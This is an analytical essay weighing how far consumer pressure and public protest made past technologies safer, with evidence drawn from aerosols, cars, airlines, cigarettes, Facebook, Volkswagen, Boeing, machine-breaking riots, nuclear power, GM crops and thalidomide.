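In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs were the gases that pushed hairspray and deodorant out of the can. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott, and many Americans joined it. Aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 per cent, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The federal ban did not begin until October 1978.

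Some companies also acted before the government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, announced that it would stop using CFCs. The company, now called SC Johnson, says one industry executive told it to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Other large consumer brands followed. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), this put at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer.

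Officials took longer to act. In the same month, the task force of the Council on Environmental Quality and Federal Council for Science and Technology (1975) left the decision to a pending report from the National Academy of Sciences. In July, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected an environmental group's demand for action because it thought there was too little evidence. The academy confirmed the chemists' theory in September 1976 but advised the government to wait before regulating. Federal agencies still proposed a phase-out a month later, which took effect two years after that.

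It is hard to say how much of the 41 per cent was due to buyers. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits the boycott and points out that companies had replacements in use before governments acted. But Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and by 1977 every manufacturer knew that a federal ban was likely. The official figures also measure propellant, so they don't distinguish customers who gave up sprays from manufacturers who changed the gas. And since scientists had called for the boycott and environmental groups had gone to court, this wasn't pure self-correction. Still, Johnson Wax made its announcement 16 months before the federal proposal, so at least part of the response came before a national ban was close.

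Replacing the gas was also easy. Hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs, and a pump worked nearly as well for many products. Buyers achieved much less with the uses other than sprays, which according to the CPSC produced about 40 per cent of CFC emissions. They had no such easy substitute for the coolant in a refrigerator, for example. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in sprays. DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay more while the old chemicals were still on sale. European producers meanwhile kept selling CFCs for sprays.

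The prospect of a law finally changed DuPont's position. In 1986, after British scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, the company came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it did so partly out of self-interest, because it expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the old ones, and only regulation could create a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. Buyers had dealt with the part of the problem that was cheapest to fix, but public interest had then faded, which made it easier for companies to put off the rest.

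### Cars

In December 1954, researchers at Cornell University published evidence that being thrown from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of serious injury. Many drivers had believed that being thrown clear was safer. Doctors' organisations were already urging carmakers to install seat belts. Ford decided to make safety a selling point. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly on impact, and buyers could add belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

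Ford dropped the safety theme within about six months. The usual interpretation, given in The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, is that the campaign didn't increase sales and that many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

Ronan disputed this in *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent, in a year when industry sales fell by about a quarter. Forty-five per cent of buyers ordered the padding and between 11 and 14 per cent ordered belts, whereas only 4 per cent had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that the company needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to selling 50 a month.

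Ronan's figures refute the claim that safety drove customers away, but they don't show that it won many over. Power steering cost far more than belts, so comparing the two overstates the appeal of belts, which at least six in seven buyers declined. Customers may not have been the reason the campaign ended, either. Ronan repeats an account by the campaigner Ralph Nader in which General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop, because talk of collisions might put people off cars in general. If Nader was right, Ford's largest competitor helped end the campaign before anyone could learn how much demand would grow.

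People who did want belts had trouble telling good ones from bad. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two thirds failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options on their cars. Standards would have helped, but the carmakers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, had opposed a project to write them.

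Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. Congress unanimously passed a federal car safety law, which President Johnson signed that September, ten months after the book appeared. New cars had to have seat belts from January 1968, 13 years after the Cornell report but only about two years after public anger became widespread.

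Buyers reacted to the book as well. Sales of the Chevrolet Corvair, the car Nader attacked in his first chapter, fell by more than half between 1965 and 1966, partly because of competition from the new Ford Mustang. General Motors had already redesigned the suspension for the 1965 model, which means many customers abandoned the car after the company had fixed its main fault. Their reaction may have frightened other manufacturers, but it didn't make the Corvair safer.

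Most people didn't use seat belts even when every car had them. In 1983, about 14 per cent of American drivers wore one, roughly the share of Ford's customers who had ordered belts in 1956. Nobody had to pay extra for a belt by then, but many people found it a nuisance or thought that they wouldn't crash. Use rose to around 90 per cent only after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

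Crash-test ratings are better evidence for buyer pressure. The US government began publishing test results in 1979 and added star ratings in the 1990s, when a research institute funded by insurers started its own tests. In 1997 a European programme gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star for protecting adults. Sales dropped, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. When the American insurers' institute introduced a harder frontal test in 2012, only 3 of the first 11 luxury cars tested did acceptably well, and manufacturers redesigned many models to pass. Governments and insurers, rather than typical buyers or manufacturers, paid for and produced this information, and companies competed on the results once they were available.

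We can't tell from the death rate alone who deserves credit for safer driving. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019, a decline of roughly 3 per cent a year both before and after the law. The rate had risen slightly in the five years before Congress acted, so the law may have restarted a stalled decline, but roads, medical care and drivers' habits were changing too. Ronan links a fall in the late 1950s to Ford's campaign. That is hard to believe, because the belts sold that year went into well under 1 per cent of the cars on the road.

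Narayanan sees hope in this history because, as the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger summarises his view, building cars with very poor safety engineering stopped making business sense once people saw safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. That seems right about the period after 1966, but it took a bestselling book, a corporate scandal and an act of Congress to shift responsibility to manufacturers.

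### Airlines

Buyer pressure should work well in air travel, because the customers are on board when an aircraft crashes, newspapers report every major accident, and investigators usually work out the cause. Flying is also very safe. On US domestic jets, a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, even though the government had stopped controlling fares and routes. However, the federal government had regulated aircraft safety since 1926, so the low death rate could be due more to inspectors than to passengers.

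Economists have tried to separate the two with event studies, which measure how far a share price moved after an event beyond what the market as a whole would explain. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the early ones. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. That is small compared with the loss of an aircraft and everyone in it, although insurance usually covers most of the direct cost.

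If investors were penalising carelessness, shares should fall further when the airline was at fault. In one study, they fell by about 2.3 per cent over two days after 34 crashes that involved pilot error, and by about half as much after 22 crashes where the airline wasn't to blame. The study concluded that the market punishes only guilty airlines, but Rose noted that the difference could easily be chance. More recently, *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines* (Alcaide, Celani and colleagues, 2022) found that airlines' shares fell after fatal crashes whatever the cause. It examined only eight accidents, between 2001 and 2015, which is too few to settle the matter. Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* accepts that prices move sharply after accidents but denies that this gives airlines a direct reason to be safer. It attributes the movements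 to investors who treat airline shares as short-term bets.

After an accident, passengers stay away for a while. When an engine failure brought down a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, a third of the people who would normally have booked a DC-10 in the first two weeks avoided it. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of their earlier level. Across 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a larger effect in Taiwan, where airlines that had accidents lost about 22 per cent of their monthly traffic for two and a half months. Their competitors lost about 5 per cent too, so some passengers were avoiding flying altogether rather than choosing a safer airline.

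A short boycott doesn't prove that buyer pressure is weak. Rose points out that even the safest airline will occasionally have an accident, and passengers who already knew this would have no reason to change their minds after one crash. They might still abandon an airline that became careless, and the fear of losing them could keep airlines careful without any visible boycott. But passengers who pay no attention to safety would also keep booking. The studies Rose reviewed can't distinguish between these two explanations.

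A very bad reputation does seem to hurt an airline. When a ValuJet flight crashed in Florida in 1996 and killed all 110 people on board, shareholders in ValuJet and other cheap airlines lost heavily, while owners of the major airlines gained. ValuJet merged with a smaller company the next year and took its name. Savage thinks passengers can spot a notorious airline but can't rank the ordinary ones by safety, because crashes are too rare and maintenance records too hard to interpret. An airline that spent more on safety than its competitors couldn't convince customers of it. It would also hesitate to advertise the extra spending, for much the same reason that General Motors reportedly disliked Ford's campaign.

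The companies that build aircraft usually suffer less. Alcaide and colleagues found no fall in manufacturers' shares. *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) did find a drop of nearly 0.5 per cent after a typical accident, and returns differed strikingly depending on the likely cause. The big exception in Rose's review was the Chicago DC-10 crash of 1979, which killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, lost about 10 per cent of its market value in four days, and another 10 per cent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the DC-10. Yet a comparison of 18 routes in the six months before and after found no systematic change in passengers' behaviour. Investors may have worried more about what the regulator would do than about travellers avoiding the plane.

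Two other findings in Rose's review suggest that pressure from customers wasn't enough. Airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year, and this pattern was strongest among small and mid-sized airlines. An airline short of money may therefore spend less on safety just when it most needs to keep its passengers. And when the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, their passenger death rate fell by more than half, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather caused fewer accidents. Passengers already had a strong interest in safety before the new rules, but that had not led to the same improvement.

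### Cigarettes

Two studies published in 1950, one British and one American, found that smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer. By the end of 1953, magazines had reported the findings to millions of readers, and cigarette sales in the United States dipped. In January 1954, manufacturers responded with a newspaper advertisement in which they promised to support research and questioned whether the link was real. They also sold far more filter cigarettes, which rose from less than 1 per cent of the US market in 1950 to about half in 1960, and overall sales recovered.

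Smokers who switched were trying to buy safety, as the theory expects, but they mostly got reassurance. Kent, a cigarette brand, advertised its filter as a health protection and used asbestos in it from 1952 to 1956. Customers could not check such claims, because the diseases cigarettes cause take decades to develop and a smoker can't tell from a cough which brand is less deadly.

Companies repeated the mistake with "light" cigarettes, this time with official help. From 1967 the US government measured tar and nicotine by having machines smoke each brand in a fixed way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter to let in air, which diluted the smoke and lowered the readings. But smokers took deeper puffs, smoked more or covered the holes with their fingers, so they took in about as much as before. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that half a century of changes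 in cigarette design had benefited public health. The Surgeon General later concluded that these changes had probably increased the risk of one type of lung cancer. Link 5 of the argument failed here, though the earlier links held, because companies responded to pressure from buyers by improving the measurements without reducing the danger.

American cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's first report on smoking. Warning labels followed in 1966 and a ban on television and radio advertising in 1971. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. Millions of people quit because they feared for their health, which is a clear example of buyer pressure. Taxes, smoking bans and lawsuits also helped, but the decline still took more than half a century. The best substitute for cigarettes was not smoking,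 which many customers found the hardest option to choose because nicotine is addictive.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect data on their friends too. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million. Nearly all of them had never installed the quiz, so being careful about what they installed couldn't have protected them.

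"Delete Facebook" became a popular slogan. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 42 per cent of American adult users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26 per cent said they had deleted the app from their phone. Yet Facebook had about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada throughout 2018. Worldwide, the number of daily users grew by about 9 per cent, and revenue rose by more than a third. Both sets of figures can be accurate if people took a break and came back, but anyone relying on the survey alone would have greatly overestimated the threat to Facebook's business.

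Leaving Facebook was hard because people's friends, photographs and local groups were all there. Some who left moved to Instagram, which Facebook also owned. The company's shares fell by about 18 per cent in ten days and had recovered by May. In July they fell by about 19 per cent in one day, after executives forecast slower growth and higher costs, including more spending on security. Investors reacted at least as badly to the prospect of lower profits as they had to the scandal.

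Facebook began to stop apps from collecting friends' data in 2014, before most of the public knew about the problem. The heaviest penalty came from the Federal Trade Commission, which fined the company $5 billion in July 2019 and imposed new privacy controls. The fine came three and a half years after the *Guardian* first reported on Cambridge Analytica's data, and was about 9 per cent of one year's revenue.

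### Volkswagen and Boeing

Pessimists have a simpler argument against relying on buyers, which is that careless companies often do well. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Volkswagen and Boeing as examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing played down flaws in the flight control system of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The supplement argues that both companies "were, and remain, giants", and that habitually cutting corners hasn't obviously made them less competitive, even after the consequences of getting caught.

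Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only during emissions tests. A non-profit group and researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road, and the EPA made it public in September 2015. Volkswagen's shares then lost about a third of their value in two days. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion, nearly three times its 2014 profit.

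Most of what the diesel emissions scandal cost Volkswagen went on fines, settlements, buying back cars and repairs. Very little came from lost customers, and in 2016 Volkswagen overtook Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker. People who lived near roads had breathed the extra nitrogen oxides, while the cars' owners had enjoyed better performance and fuel economy. Buyers did turn against diesel engines in general. Diesel's share of new cars in the European Union fell from about half in 2015 to about 30 per cent in 2019, though many drivers also feared that cities would ban diesel cars.

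Even a penalty of this size may not deter a company that expects to go undetected. Suppose pollution controls that met the rules would have cost €300 a car. Cheating on 11 million cars would then have saved €3.3 billion, about a tenth of the eventual bill. Any executive who put the chance of getting caught below one in ten would have expected cheating to be profitable, and Volkswagen did avoid getting caught for seven years.

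Boeing supports the pessimists' case less well. The first 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and the second in March 2019, after which regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. US airlines couldn't fly it again for 20 months. The crisis directly cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company dismissed its chief executive. It lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, about $36 billion altogether, although the pandemic and trouble with other programmes caused much of this. Boeing had delivered more airliners than Airbus every year from 2012 to 2018 but then fell behind, though it is still a very large company.

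Here too, regulators did more than buyers. Passengers often don't know which model they will fly on. Airlines are the direct customers, and one that wanted to switch to Airbus faced a wait of several years and the cost of retraining its 737 pilots, so Boeing kept most of its orders. The losses didn't end careless work at Boeing either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

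The pessimists are right that these companies survived and that their customers mostly forgave them, but cutting corners was not cheap. The companies paid after the harm was done, and regulators and courts imposed most of the cost.

### Which conditions mattered

The table scores these cases on four conditions that should make buyer pressure stronger. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several. "Partly" under the first condition means that buyers share the harm with many other people or, in Boeing's case, that passengers bear it while airlines choose the aircraft.

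| Case | Buyer bears the harm | Harm is visible | Source can be traced | Good substitute exists | What buyers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, and cheap | A large fall in about three years, with a ban approaching |
| Cars | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since drivers often took the blame | Yes, once ratings existed | Little before 1966, more after crash ratings |
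| Airlines | Yes | Yes | Usually | On some routes | Boycotts of weeks or months, and ruin for a few notorious airlines |
| Cigarettes | Mostly | No, for decades | Partly | Poor, because of addiction | A slow decline, after a long detour through filters |
| Facebook | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Poor | Almost no lasting change |
| Volkswagen | Partly | No | Yes, after road tests | Yes | A shift away from diesel, but not from the company |
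| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly | Yes | Yes | Limited by waiting lists | Some lost orders |

A product's total score on the conditions doesn't predict how buyers responded. Airlines score at least as high as aerosols, because passengers bear the harm themselves and can see it, yet passengers came back within months while CFC sprays went into lasting decline. The availability of a good substitute seems to matter most. Mild concern about a distant harm was enough to change what people bought when switching was easy, as with sprays. Smokers and Facebook users found switching harder, and they changed slowly or not at all, even when they feared for their lives or were angry at the company.

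The next condition is that buyers can trace the harm to a product, because they need to know what to avoid. Shoppers could learn which cans contained CFCs, and later they could use ratings to compare the safety of cars. Traceability isn't enough by itself, as Boeing's customers found. Whether the harm is visible matters less than one might expect. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning in 1975, but people trusted the scientists who warned them. Buyers have a motive to act when they bear the harm themselves, but smokers and drivers had that motive for decades and often chose reassurance or convenience instead.

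These seven cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, so they can't show how often buyer pressure works. Most are famous because something went badly wrong, which probably makes buyers look weaker than they are. Few people write a history of customers quietly dropping a dangerous product and its maker improving it. The cases also exclude dangers that nobody traced to a product, which would count against buyers. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and thalidomide are left out too, though protesters or officials mattered more than customers there. Finally, knowing that people switched to a substitute makes it easier to decide that the substitute was good enough.

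## What did public protest do to earlier technologies?

Protesters can stop a technology for everyone, including the people who still want it, which customers can rarely do. They have found it much harder to make a technology safer. English workers smashed machines from 1811 and again in 1830, and in the late twentieth century voters in many rich countries turned against nuclear power and genetically modified crops. These technologies mostly became rarer, moved elsewhere or carried on as before. The main exception is thalidomide, a drug that harmed thousands of babies in the womb. The alarm over it led to better tests for every new medicine.

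### The Luddites and Captain Swing

In March 1811, workers in the Nottingham stocking trade began smashing knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Within about a year the attacks had spread to Yorkshire, where croppers (skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears) destroyed shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms. The knitters objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings from cut-up cloth, hired people who had served no apprenticeship and paid less than the customary rate. They accepted the frame itself, which was more than 200 years old. Their leaders also asked Parliament to regulate the trade. The Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

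The government made frame breaking a capital crime and sent about 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The machines kept spreading. According to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*, Yorkshire had about 100 mechanically driven shears in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817, by which time more than a third of the croppers had no work.

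Farm labourers had more success in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In the second half of 1830, labourers attacked 514 threshing machines. They also burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The army put down the riots and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19.

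Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26 per cent of the parishes with machines and 14 per cent of those without. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, which would distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, though they had not been more riotous before then.

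By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records miss most of the machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had advertised one. The result that matters more for later technologies is that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near a manufacturing town, where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth concluded in an LSE blog post that governments might do better to expand welfare and alternative jobs than to slow technology down.

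It is less certain that the riots delayed the machines. The 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the published article. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé earlier judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the farm labourers were the most effective machine breakers of the century. If so, the labourers won some years of winter work, although nobody redesigned the thresher to suit them.

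In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey explains why the state was so harsh. Earlier rulers had often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest. By 1811 manufacturers had gained influence in Britain, and the government worried more about losing trade to foreign rivals than about unrest. Hardly any of the rioters could vote, so these are cases of protest by people whom politicians had little reason to fear at the polls.

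### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power could vote. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and people living nearby received on average about as much as they get from natural sources in two days. Public opinion still turned against nuclear power, and between 1980 and 1984 companies abandoned 32 reactors that they had begun to build, compared with only three before then.

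*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that without the Three Mile Island accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors, and that cleaner air would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths by 2020. The estimate of deaths depends on the bold assumption that reactors would have kept growing until they were about three times as powerful as today's. Electricity companies had also made 40 per cent of their reactor cancellations before the accident, because costs were rising and demand was growing slowly. None of the reactors that American companies ordered between 1974 and 1978 ever produced power.

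Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, blame the slowdown in nuclear power on the disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. Until then, the average democracy with nuclear power had been adding about one reactor a year. The rate fell at once to less than one every two years, and later to almost nothing. But a reactor can take a decade to build, so some of the slowdown after 1986 must reflect ordering decisions from the 1970s. Fear seems to have deepened and prolonged a slump that high costs had begun.

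Some of the opposition to nuclear power appears to have come from fossil-fuel interests rather than fear of radiation. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power. They didn't talk more about clean air or health in general, which suggests that they were defending coal.

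Voters also applied pressure. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared Swedish municipalities that had received different amounts of Chernobyl fallout. People in the more contaminated places were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, after allowing for their earlier views on nuclear power. This tendency was strongest among people who followed local news closely. In Ukraine, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, protesters persuaded candidates in the 1990 elections to oppose nuclear power, and parliament declared a five-year ban on new reactors. It lifted the ban in 1993 during an energy shortage, and later governments promoted nuclear power again.

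The reactors that stayed open became safer in some ways. After Three Mile Island, operators got full-size simulators of their own control rooms and new emergency procedures. After Chernobyl, engineers corrected design faults in the other Soviet reactors of the same type. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) studied 174 nuclear accidents and found that costly ones became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. The median damage per accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after.

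However, the worst accidents became more severe. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues note that better control of a complex system often prevents small failures but leaves it exposed to rare, enormous ones.

Public opposition may also have made nuclear power more dangerous than it needed to be. Democracies that stopped building reactors still needed electricity, so they ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues calculate that this made democracies' reactors nearly four years older, relative to those in other countries, than they would otherwise have been. Blocking a new version of a technology can thus prolong the use of an older, less safe one. Engineers expect 3 to 60 cases of core damage per 100 million years of operation from newer designs, and about 1,000 from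 older ones. These rates are predictions, however, and Wheatley and colleagues found that the actual accident rate had been roughly steady since 1990.

### The German phase-out

Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and the Green Party grew partly out of that movement. A coalition that included the Greens agreed around 2000 to close every reactor by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later postponed the closures. After the Fukushima accident, some 250,000 people demonstrated. Within days of the accident, the government suspended that postponement and took eight older reactors offline, which never reopened. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

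Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) first put the cost to society at $12 billion a year. A draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) attributed over 70 per cent of this to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still accounting for most of it. They concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

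WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives a higher total of 19,200 deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), and more than 24,000 in another version of the report. These numbers are probably too high, since even the economists' early figure of 1,100 a year comes to only about 13,000 over the 12 years from 2011 to 2023. But nobody has plausibly estimated that the closures saved lives by preventing likely accidents.

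Even so, 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests this was because people can picture a nuclear accident, and many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

Japan reacted even more strongly, shutting down all its reactors for a time. Fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a brief on an earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, they extended their estimates to the whole country and judged that these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years. The evacuation caused most of the accident's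 deaths, an estimated 1,232, compared with about 130 projected from radiation.

Nuclear power continued where governments wanted it enough. France kept building reactors through the 1980s despite large protests, and came to get about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Most new construction has since been in China and other countries where voters have little say. China would probably have built its reactors whatever Germany did, but protesters reduced their own countries' influence over how others design and run reactors.

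### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Before 1990, most Europeans had barely heard of genetically modified crops, and Europe had almost no rules for them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, according to *Go Mobilize* (Harrison, 2023), a study of what AI protesters can learn from the campaign against the crops.

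No accident with a genetically modified crop caused the protests in Europe. The crops arrived there in 1996, in the same month that the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". Early the next year, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither event had any logical connection with modified maize or soya, but officials had assured the public for years that British beef was safe, so people had reason to doubt the next assurance about food.

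Britain's main supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products between March 1998 and spring 1999. Switching was easy, as it had been with aerosol sprays, because ordinary soya and maize cost nearly the same and shoppers saw no benefit in the modified kind. Several governments had already banned modified crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, five of them refused to approve any more, which began a moratorium of several years. Strict labelling rules followed. By 2018, European farmers grew only about 100,000 hectares of modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

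Europe's rules on genetically modified crops bore little relation to any hazard that scientists could measure. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 research groups, and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was worse for human health, though they described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers. The European rules focused heavily on whether a plant was genetically modified and much less on what the new plant did.

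Much of the technology moved out of Europe. European farmers still feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it genetically modified, and shops don't have to label meat from animals fed on it. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina in 2012. Attitudes have softened slowly, and in December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, a quarter of a century after the moratorium began.

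### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing limbs and other injuries. Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, identified the cause in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the American distributor for better evidence that it was safe. The country narrowly avoided widespread harm, but the distributor had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American babies.

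Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices. By June 1962 his opponents had greatly weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. Congress passed a stronger bill with no votes against it, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

The previous law also followed a disaster. It was passed in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and it already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object in time. The 1962 law required the FDA to approve each drug before it could be sold. Companies also had to prove, with "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that it worked.

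The second requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. Kefauver's staff had wanted the rule for other reasons, and the scandal won them enough votes to pass it. The rule still proved valuable. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products already on the market, it judged nearly a third ineffective.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law did more harm than good, because the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half and patients lost treatments that would have helped them. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law passed and also occurred in countries without such a law. People still disagree about how much delay to accept for better evidence, but no major country has gone back to selling medicines without proof that they work. In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide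 for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it.

### Dread and measured danger

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them 7th. People most feared hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and imposed on them, or that were new and invisible. Experts' rankings followed annual deaths more closely.

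*Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma, adds that people resist a technology when they expect to lose from it, especially if the risks seem immediate and the benefits distant or limited to a few. Established industries encourage this resistance. American dairy farmers, for example, won taxes on margarine, and several states required its makers to dye it pink. Harrison found that Europeans were much happier with genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see the benefits.

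The Swing rioters don't fit this pattern. Winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, so the labourers had good evidence of the loss they were reacting to. Thalidomide fits only partly, because it was both frightening and extremely dangerous.

Past deaths are also an incomplete guide to how much people should fear a technology. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a finding that replacing America's reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. The comparison is strong, but nuclear power's good record is partly the result of rules that worried people demanded. A single disaster can also do more damage than all the earlier ones combined, as Fukushima did in financial cost, so a few decades without one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Past deaths are even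 less useful for judging the risk of human extinction, since there can be no earlier cases to count.

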